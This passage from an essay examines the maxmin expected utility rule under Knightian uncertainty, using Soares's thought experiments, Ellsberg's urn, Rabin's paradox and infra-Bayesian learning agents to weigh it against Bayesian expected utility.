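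Perry would choose the known odds in both of Ellsberg's choices in every version of the experiment. Among actual bettors, 48.5% did so when the filler was malevolent and 57.5% in the standard version, but only 22.6% did so when the filler was benevolent. Most of this last group backed one of the two uncertain colours instead. That makes sense for a Bayesian with even a slight hunch about which colour the filler would favour. An MMEU agent with no idea which colour the filler favoured would have stayed with the known odds, since there might be no balls of the colour it backed.

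The results for the standard version did not differ significantly from those for the malevolent one, which suggests that many people treat the experimenter as an opponent. This fits Soares's account of ordinary suspicion. The experiment is weaker evidence about what people do when nobody has a stake in the odds, because a benevolent filler both eases bettors' suspicion and gives them a reason to guess a colour. It also had only 104 bettors across the three versions. An experiment like this can't show that Percy is wrong, since he says he isn't suspicious of anyone.

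### The Game of Drawers

Soares invented the Game of Drawers to show that the MMEU rule doesn't keep people safe in the worst case, although that apparent safety is part of why people like it. A player faces one of two boxes and must open drawer A or drawer B. The player has Knightian uncertainty about which box it is but trusts the odds inside it.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
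| Drawer A | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 (average $3) | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 (average $5) | $3 |
| Drawer B | gain $2 | gain $10 | $2 |

An MMEU agent whose utility is proportional to money compares the figures in the last column and opens drawer A. It then has a 99% chance of losing $1,000, whichever box it faces. For a Bayesian who assigns probability q to Box 1, drawer A is worth 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q dollars, and drawer B is worth 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q dollars. Drawer A is better only if q is greater than 5/6. If the Bayesian considers the two boxes equally likely, drawer B is worth $6 and drawer A is worth $4.

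Soares expects most people to open drawer B. He says the MMEU agent is too defensive about which box it faces and gambles on what is inside "just as recklessly as a Bayesian would".

The last part of that complaint deserves a closer look. A Bayesian who values money in the same way and knows they face Box 1 will also open drawer A, and risk $1,000 for an average gain of one more dollar. Soares's usual defence of Bayesians is that dollars aren't utility, but the same defence is available to Percy. Suppose an MMEU agent has $10,000 and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. In Box 1, the expected utility of drawer A is

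0.99 × ln(9,000) + 0.01 × ln(109,300) ≈ 9.130

and the utility of drawer B is ln(10,002) ≈ 9.211. Box 2 is slightly better for both drawers, so these are the lowest figures, and the agent opens drawer B. It isn't a close decision, because for this agent drawer A is as bad as a certain loss of about $770. The agent would need a fortune of roughly $50 million before it preferred drawer A, and by then it could easily afford to lose $1,000.

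The game shows that the MMEU rule doesn't itself supply caution about known odds. People who use the rule needn't be reckless, though, because they can get that caution from their utilities, as Bayesians do.

If we restate the payoffs in units of utility, the MMEU agent will open drawer A regardless of how it feels about money. The 99% chance of losing 1,000 units is then no longer an objection, since Soares would take such a gamble himself if its average payoff were higher. The remaining objection is that the agent gives up 5 units in Box 2 to gain 1 in Box 1, which looks wasteful to anyone who thinks both boxes are reasonably likely. Percy and Soares disagree about whether that trade is worth making.

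### Does caution belong in the utilities?

Soares thinks that cautious people don't need a new decision rule, because they can put their caution into their utilities. His example is a fair thousand-sided die. He can have $100 for certain, or $101 on every face except the 1, on which he pays $898. He would take the certain $100, because the loss would hurt more than the extra dollars would please him.

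He says that this costs him $1 in expected money, but that is a slip. On average, the gamble pays

(999 × $101 − $898) / 1,000 = $100.001

so it is better by a tenth of a cent. The $1 is the difference summed over all thousand faces. The correct figure makes his refusal easier to explain. For someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000, the risk makes the gamble worse by about 5¢. This easily outweighs a tenth of a cent, but would not come close to outweighing a dollar.

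Soares then changes the dollars to units of utility, and takes the gamble "in a heartbeat". The −898 already includes the frustration of losing and any depression that follows, and the 101 includes any sadness he would feel about the version of himself who lost. If he still felt reluctant, he would conclude that he had got the numbers wrong.

Soares treats a larger version of Percy's coin toss the same way. One bet pays $2,000,001 on heads, another pays the same on tails, and each costs $1,000,000. At a credence of 0.5, each bet has an expected profit of 50¢, and taking both guarantees a profit of $1. Even with a definite credence in heads, Soares would refuse either bet alone, because losing a million dollars would be a disaster for him, but he would accept the pair.

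This works for a million dollars but not for 50¢. For someone with logarithmic utility and $10,000, the risk in either of Percy's original bets lowers its value by less than a hundredth of a cent. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) shows that the problem extends to much larger stakes. Suppose an expected utility maximizer refuses, at any level of wealth, an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. Then the next $11 must be worth no more to them than the last $10, so each of those dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much on average. Since they would also refuse the bet if they were $21 richer, the value of a dollar must fall by at least the same fraction again. If they gained $900, another dollar would be worth less than 2% of what it was worth to them before.

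The consequences are absurd. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Restricting the refusals to lower levels of wealth doesn't help much. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they have less than $350,000 will, at $340,000, refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

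Rabin attributes people's refusals to loss aversion. In his account, they judge a bet by what they might gain or lose rather than by how much they would have afterwards. Soares's utilities can account for this because they include how it feels to lose. Some commenters on *Rabin's Paradox*, a LessWrong post about the argument, similarly defend the refusals by counting a dislike of gambling or the special value of emergency savings. But Soares also regards loss aversion as a bias that people should overcome. If Percy overcame it, he would have no reason under Soares's method to refuse a 50¢ bet at even credences.

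Rabin's argument doesn't favour the MMEU rule either. When Percy knows that a coin is fair, his rule reduces to expected utility maximization, so he faces the same absurd consequences if he refuses small bets because his utility function is curved. Safra and Segal argue in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2006) that many other alternatives to expected utility have the same problem.

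A deeper worry is that Soares assumes the theory he is defending. He says he is neutral about risk in units of utility, and for known odds this is true by definition. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, we infer an agent's utilities from its choices between gambles with known odds, and assign the numbers so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Percy can accept this. Because he knows the odds on a fair die, his credence set contains only one distribution, and he takes the gamble on a thousand-sided die in units of utility just as Soares does.

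Percy and Soares disagree about *unknown* odds, and the definition doesn't determine how to value those gambles. To get from known odds to unknown ones, Soares needs a further principle, such as Savage's sure-thing principle, that a preference between two actions shouldn't depend on cases in which both have the same result. Most people's choices in Ellsberg's problem violate this principle, since adding a prize for yellow to both 1a and 1b turns them into 2a and 2b, and their preference reverses. There may be good arguments for the principle, but Soares doesn't give one when he says that anyone who seems to do better by another rule has "misplaced" the label "utility".

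In Soares's own example, Caul maximizes expected utility if we count the expected dollars of the worst-placed copy as utility. Percy could maximize expected utility in the same way, and then Percy's decision rule would contain no mistake. Soares would have to say that these are bad things to value, which may well be right, but it doesn't follow from what "utility" means.

### A billion to one

People also defend the MMEU rule as humble, because we often don't know what our credence should be and the rule seems to account for that. Soares replies with a case in which the rule gives a very bad answer.

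Suppose the unbalanced match is over. A trusted friend has encoded the result in a logical formula that is true if Anabel won and false if she lost, but the formula is so complicated that you haven't yet worked out whether it is true. A perfect reasoner would know at once, so you might say that your credence in Anabel's victory should be either 0 or 1, though you don't know which. A bookie now offers you odds of a billion to one on the player of your choice.

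If you use the MMEU rule with credences of 0 and 1 that Anabel will win, you will refuse a $1 bet on either player. The worst case is a credence of 0 for a bet on Anabel and a credence of 1 for a bet on Zara, and in each you are sure to lose the dollar. Raising the odds makes no difference, because you receive no payout in the worst case. (Letting a coin choose the player would change the calculation.) A Bayesian with a credence of 50% values either bet at about $500 million.

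Percy could answer that he chose the wrong set. His set should contain the credences that his evidence leaves open for someone with his abilities, not those of someone who has finished the calculation. This answer is reasonable, and he already relies on something like it. His own coin has landed, so anyone who saw it would have a credence of 0 or 1 in heads, yet he uses [0.4, 0.6]. If his set contained 0 and 1 instead, he would refuse to bet on heads alone or on tails alone at any odds.

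But the answer also leads Soares to ask why Percy should treat his two uncertainties differently. Percy doesn't know how someone weighted the coin or how it landed, yet he assumes the worst about the weighting and averages over the ways it could have landed.

### An arbitrary line

Soares thinks there is no good answer. If Percy treated none of his uncertainty as Knightian, he would be a Bayesian. If he treated all of it as Knightian, his credence set would contain every possible distribution, and he would have to choose the action with the best worst *outcome*, a rule called maximin. Soares thinks this is hopeless in any complicated situation, because the worst outcome of a bet is that you were wrong about the laws of physics and everyone is about to be tortured forever, not that you lose the bet. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* holds that Knightian uncertainty is real,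 but also that maximin has serious problems.

Percy has to draw a line somewhere between the two extremes to avoid both. Perry and Caul have a reason for where they draw theirs, because they think some of their uncertainty corresponds to something in the world, either a choice nature makes or a set of worlds that exist. Percy has no such reason, and Soares says his own uncertainty is all in his head.

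"Arbitrary" seems too strong for the simplest cases. In Ellsberg's urn, the bettor knows how many balls are red but not how many are black, and it isn't arbitrary to notice the difference. But a Bayesian can notice it too, so Percy still needs a reason to act as if the urn held the worst mix of black and yellow balls while averaging over which ball is drawn.

An economist might reply that nobody has to draw the line in advance, because under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms a person's credence set comes from their preferences and so records where they draw it. That works for describing a person's choices, but it doesn't help someone decide where the line ought to be. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object even to the descriptive use, because a modeller who can choose the set freely can fit almost anything.

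Soares allows one exception to his claim that uncertainty is in the head. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs, each in a different branch of the universe. Someone might care a great deal that humanity survives in at least one branch, and much less about how many branches it survives in. Such a person would work harder to raise the share of branches where humanity survives from zero than to raise it by the same amount from a higher starting point. Soares doesn't think this is necessarily crazy, though he still wouldn't apply the MMEU rule to quantum events.

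### What he concedes

Soares doesn't object to most of the practical advice associated with Knightian uncertainty, or even to the label, as long as people don't use it to justify a separate decision rule.

He also accepts that the rule may be a useful heuristic for humans. We choose between amounts of money, time and friendship rather than units of utility, and most of these things matter less the more we have of them. The people who offer us bets often have ulterior motives. We are also overconfident, and tend to confuse what we expect with the best that could happen. Someone who makes these mistakes may do better by concentrating on a bad case than by trying to calculate an average. Soares claims that the rule would be useless to a person without these biases who could work out the utility of every option.

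The MMEU rule's value as a heuristic depends on which mistakes people make. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who thinks that typical investors aren't cautious enough when the other side of a deal knows more than they do, and are too cautious when the other side is equally ignorant. The rule might help with the first mistake but would worsen the second. Zeckhauser advises investors to ask how much they know compared with the other side, which is closer to what Soares's Bayesian does.

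Some evidence also suggests that people who are averse to ambiguity often have trouble handling probabilities. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an experiment by Yoram Halevy with compound lotteries, in which the prize in one lottery is a ticket for another. A person who follows the standard theory multiplies the chances together and treats the result as a single lottery. Of the subjects whose choices fitted the theory, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of the other subjects were averse to it. This supports Soares's view that human ambiguity aversion is mostly a bias, although only 16% of subjects were in the first group. The result also doesn't apply to Percy, who can multiply probabilities correctly and still wants to refuse the bets.

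## Could an ideal agent have reason to use the MMEU rule?

Soares concluded that the MMEU rule is unsuitable as a general rule for ideal agents, which lack the biases that might excuse humans for using it. A commenter on his first post gave a better argument for this than any in the posts, because it relies only on the choices the rule itself leads to.

Suppose a bookie tosses a fair coin to decide which of Percy's two bets to offer him. Heads brings the heads bet on the mysterious coin, tails brings the tails bet, and Percy must accept or decline before the toss. If p is the probability that the mysterious coin came up heads, accepting is worth

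½(110p − 50) + ½(110(1 − p) − 50) = 5 cents

The unknown p cancels out, so Percy wins with a probability of exactly one half however the mysterious coin was weighted. His worst case is therefore an expected gain of 5¢, and he accepts.

Now suppose he sees how the fair coin landed before he decides. If it landed heads, he faces only the heads bet, which is worth −6¢ in his worst case, so he declines. If it landed tails, he declines the tails bet for the same reason. He can work out in advance that he will end up with nothing either way, so he would pay up to 5¢ not to see the toss, even though looking is free and he could ignore the result. He would also alter himself, if he could, to stop following the rule after the toss.

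Another commenter doubted that the uncertainty cancels, since Percy takes only one of the bets. Percy can still lose 50¢, which he couldn't if he took both. But he now risks it at known, even odds, and his rule allows that.

A Bayesian never has a reason to pay for ignorance in this way. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) describes I. J. Good's 1967 proof that someone who will update by Bayes's rule and then maximize expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Siniscalchi defends ambiguity-averse people who turn such evidence down, arguing that they face a real trade-off. Percy would lose the hedge that made his plan safe if he saw the toss, so his payment is understandable, but he needs protection only from his own later choices.

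Other people could also take advantage of those choices. In another commenter's example, an MMEU agent tosses a fair coin and draws from Ellsberg's urn, winning $100 on heads and black or on tails and yellow. The agent's chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. The coin lands tails, and a casino employee offers to let the agent win on red instead of yellow. The agent accepts, because red has a known chance of 1/3 and yellow might have none. But if the employee knows that the urn holds 50 yellow balls and 10 black ones, and makes the offer only after tails, the agent's overall chance of winning falls to 2/9. Suspicion of other people is usually a reason to prefer known odds, but here it is a reason to keep the bet with unknown odds.

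### Choosing a policy in advance

One reply is that the problem is how Percy updates, not his rule. Before seeing any evidence, an updateless agent chooses a policy for what to do in each case, and then follows it. With the fair coin, it compares four policies.

| Policy | Expected value in cents | Lowest value for p in [0.4, 0.6] |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whichever bet comes up | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only the heads bet | 55p − 25 | −3 |
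| Accept only the tails bet | 30 − 55p | −3 |
| Decline both | 0 | 0 |

The agent picks the first policy and sticks to it after seeing the toss, so it has no reason to pay to avoid seeing it. But it then takes a bet that the rule would value at −6¢ if applied afresh. Elga's objection to plans that bind an agent for no present reason also applies here.

The commenters disagreed about whether such an agent is still averse to ambiguity. One argued that it would choose the same policy as some Bayesian, so only agents that update would show the characteristic refusals. Another imagined an agent that can work out in advance whether its world contains only the heads bet, only the tails bet, or two copies of itself with one bet each. This agent would accept the bet in the third case and refuse it in the other two.

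Both were partly right. An updateless agent that expects only the heads bet declines it, as a Bayesian with a credence of 0.4 would. If it expects only the tails bet, it declines that, as a Bayesian with a credence of 0.6 would. For each set of expected bets, some Bayesian would choose the same policy, but no single Bayesian matches the agent across all the sets. The agent is still ambiguity-averse, though planning ahead limits how much that aversion can affect its choices.

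In Ellsberg's bets, if both choices concern the same urn, betting on black in the first and on red or yellow in the second wins one prize on average, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. The usual choice of 1a and 2b also wins one prize on average, so an updateless MMEU agent that cares about the expected number of prizes is indifferent between the two plans. With two separate urns, as in Soares's version, the bets no longer offset each other. Betting on black in the first choice and on red or yellow in the second might then win only a third of a prize on average, so the agent again prefers 1a and 2b.

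### Letting a coin choose the player

An agent can also toss its own fair coin. In Soares's billion-to-one case, Percy refuses a $1 bet on either tennis player because the credence he ought to have in Anabel's victory might be 0 or 1. Suppose he tosses a coin and backs Anabel on heads and Zara on tails. If q is the probability that Anabel won, his chance of backing the winner is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is one half for any q. Even in his worst case, the bet is worth about $500 million. So the rule doesn't force him to refuse both bets, provided he doesn't reconsider after the toss.

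The device fails if nature moves after seeing the toss. Nature could then always make the player chosen by the coin lose. The probability q would depend on the toss, the two terms would no longer add up to one half, and Percy would lose his dollar every time. To rule this out, he has to believe that the result of the match is independent of his coin, which is easy if the match is already over.

This also separates Percy from Paranoid Perry. Perry thinks nature responds to whichever bet Perry ends up with, so a coin toss doesn't help. Once they have a coin to toss, Percy should take bets that Perry refuses. This is another reason not to reject Percy's rule simply because Perry is mad.

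### Would the rule choose itself?

Pettigrew thinks that objections based on a sequence of choices, like the one from the fair coin, have "little bite", because a rule that does badly in one situation might make up for it in others. He proposes a broader test, in which an agent doesn't know which decision it will face but can choose in advance which decision theory to use. If the agent's present theory ranks some other theory above itself for this purpose, Pettigrew calls the present theory self-undermining. He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, because it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct theory.

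In his main test, the agent will have two options, each with one utility in state 1 and another in state 2. Each of the four utilities is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Expected utility theory passes this test because it picks the best option by the agent's own credences in every problem, so no other theory can have a better average across the problems.

Pettigrew then tests six rules for agents with a range of credences. Only one passes for every range, and under that rule the agent acts on the midpoint, like an ordinary Bayesian. Maximality fails, and so does the MMEU rule, for example with a range of [0.1, 0.3] or any of the ranges starting at 0 that he plots. For an agent with one of these ranges, using the midpoint has a higher minimum expected utility than using the MMEU rule.

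Percy's range of [0.4, 0.6] also fails. Because the range is symmetrical, neither rule favours either state, and each rule's average payoff is the same whatever p is. At p = 0.5, the midpoint rule always picks the better option, so it does at least as well as Percy's rule, and it does strictly better because the two sometimes disagree. But the midpoint rule averages about 0.617, and Percy's rule averages only 1/1,500 less. Even with a range of [0, 1], the MMEU rule averages 0.6. Pettigrew's test gives only a pass or a fail, and Percy might reasonably wonder whether he should give up his rule over such a small difference.

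The cause is the same as in the fair-coin case. Percy knows how likely each problem is, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another, but he ignores this when he assumes the worst in each separately. An updateless agent with his range of credences would plan for all the problems together, and its best plan here is to act on a credence of 0.5.

Several rules for total ignorance do pass, including maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome, and maximax, which ranks them by their best. These rules use no probabilities, even for which problem the agent will face. Since the agent might face a problem in which both options yield 0, the worst outcome of any theory is 0, and maximin ranks no theory above itself. Passing in this way does little to recommend a rule, and Pettigrew says that lenient rules pass more easily. Still, the contrast gives some support to Soares's charge that the MMEU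 rule draws an arbitrary line. The MMEU rule fails where maximin passes because it averages over some of the agent's uncertainty and uses the worst case for the rest.

### Agents smaller than their world

Soares's ideal agent could compute the utility of every action. "Ideal" can also mean the best theory that a real machine could run, and the main constructive case for the MMEU rule concerns this kind of ideal. That case comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice that Diffractor (Alex Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy set out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, about the theory.

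Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains the motivation. She mentions the search for an ideal decision theory that an AI could implement, and refers readers to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Benja Fallenstein, 2015). A Bayesian who gives the true world some positive weight, however small, will eventually predict well as long as they keep to one policy. Solomonoff's inductor has this assurance because it considers every program. A real machine can't use a hypothesis that takes more computation than it has, and the real world contains the machine and much else, so the true hypothesis isn't among those it considers.

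In Gelb's example, a learner assumes that it is watching independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, but the results come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses the learner has seen five heads, and by the standard formula it gives the next head a probability of (5 + 1)/(7 + 2), or two thirds. The next eight tosses are all tails. By the end of each run, the learner again gives a probability of about two thirds to the wrong side, and more data never corrects this error.

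An infra-Bayesian agent uses hypotheses that can describe only part of the world, such as that every second bit in a sequence is 0. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property, and the agent chooses its policy by applying the MMEU rule to the set. An agent betting on the bits can win every second bet by choosing 0 and skip the other bets, without needing an opinion about what produces the other bits.

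In return, the agent gets a guarantee. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that it could secure, whatever happens, if it knew that the hypothesis was true. Its regret after T rounds is the shortfall

T × V − expected total reward

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove upper bounds on this regret for agents that start without knowing which of their hypotheses are true. In the two special cases they work out, the regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees, or better if the environment is not adversarial. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already proved a similar bound for simpler problems. For a standard type of episodic learning, the new result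 reduces the growth from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2). However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, which is awkward for a theory that starts from the limits of computation.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the hypotheses. If a true hypothesis contains little information, V may be very low. If a hypothesis has to be nearly as detailed as the world to be useful, the agent has the same problem as the Bayesian.

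A commenter on Gelb's post questioned the motivation, because a learner can sometimes identify a rule that it can't compute. Suppose an unknown rule labels each network with the size of either its largest group of mutually linked points or its largest group of unlinked ones. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general. But a learner can tell the two rules apart by asking about a network in which every point is linked to every other, because the first rule gives the number of points and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and it shows that Bayesians lose their usual guarantee, but not that they will do badly.

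A commenter on Soares's first post made a similar suggestion in 2014, proposing to call uncertainty Knightian when it comes from our limited ability to compute an expectation. An agent that could prove only that an expected utility lies between a and b could then assume the worst about what it had not computed. This would give Percy a principled way to separate Knightian uncertainty from other uncertainty. Someone objected that for any history so far, there is a program that turns the rest into a hellscape, and that an agent assuming the worst would ignore how complicated and unlikely that program is.

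Infra-Bayesianism has a partial answer, because the agent can give ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses and assume the worst only within each one. Suppose it gives 95% to a hypothesis about a slot machine and 5% to one in which a meteor may kill it whatever it does. The second hypothesis lowers the value of every action equally, so the agent ignores it and plays the machine sensibly. But if it assumes the worst about *whether* the meteor is coming, it may spend its time saying goodbye instead, so somebody still has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities.

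### Updating without changing plans

Diffractor and Vanessa use two environments to illustrate how the theory also deals with the fair-coin objection. In each, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probability for which environment it is in.

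Saying "tails" after tails is best, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. A plan to also say "heads" after heads is then worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while a plan to say "tails" after heads is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees at least 0.5.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets the other branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent is indifferent between them. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the reward each environment would have given if the coin had landed tails, weighted by the probability of that branch. These weighted rewards are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Adding them to the value of the heads branch gives the same four totals as before, so the agent still says "tails".

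The same method works for Percy. Suppose he planned to accept either bet, and the fair coin lands heads. For each p, he still counts 30 − 55p cents from the tails bet he would have taken. Accepting the heads bet adds 55p − 25, for a total of 5¢ at every p. Declining leaves him with only 30 − 55p, which could be as low as −3¢. So he accepts, and he has no reason to avoid seeing the toss. He makes the same choices as the updateless agent while still updating, but he also faces the objection that his choice depends on a bet nobody offered him.

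### Does assuming the worst pay?

In Gelb's main example, Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player can refuse to bet, or answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks that his answer can't affect the truth, so he values the bet at 5¢ or more and takes it. But Omega predicts his answers and, if he would get either question wrong, asks that one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5¢ on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes this possibility in her set and refuses to bet.

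A Bayesian who chose a policy in advance, and assigned a probability of more than about 10% to an Omega like this, would also refuse, so averaging is not Bob's mistake. The Bayesian would not need a perfect model of Omega to think of this possibility. Ingrid's advantage is that she is safe without having to assign the danger a probability.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In one test, the agent chooses between two levers. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed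 probabilities equally likely would do the same. But the infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second lever even if the first kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since an adversary might be baiting the agent, but Soares disliked the same behavior in Perry.

Their other main test allows some learning. One lever pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, pulling the better lever also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. Each Bayesian starts with a probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. The table shows results for Bayesians that always pull the lever they currently think best.

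| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence in risk 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, credence in risk 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, credence in risk 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The worst-case agent does far better than a Bayesian who is badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one who is right about it. When the world is usually safe, the worst-case agent's regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The figures imply that it typically pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100.

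They also imply that each pull of the trapped lever had a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10. A Bayesian with credence c that the world is risky values the better lever at 0.7 − 10c and the other at 0.3, so it should avoid the better lever whenever c is above 4%. The Bayesian that did so badly started with a credence of 1%. One that started at 10% would have avoided the trap without any new rule, although it would have given up about as much reward in the safe worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent did.
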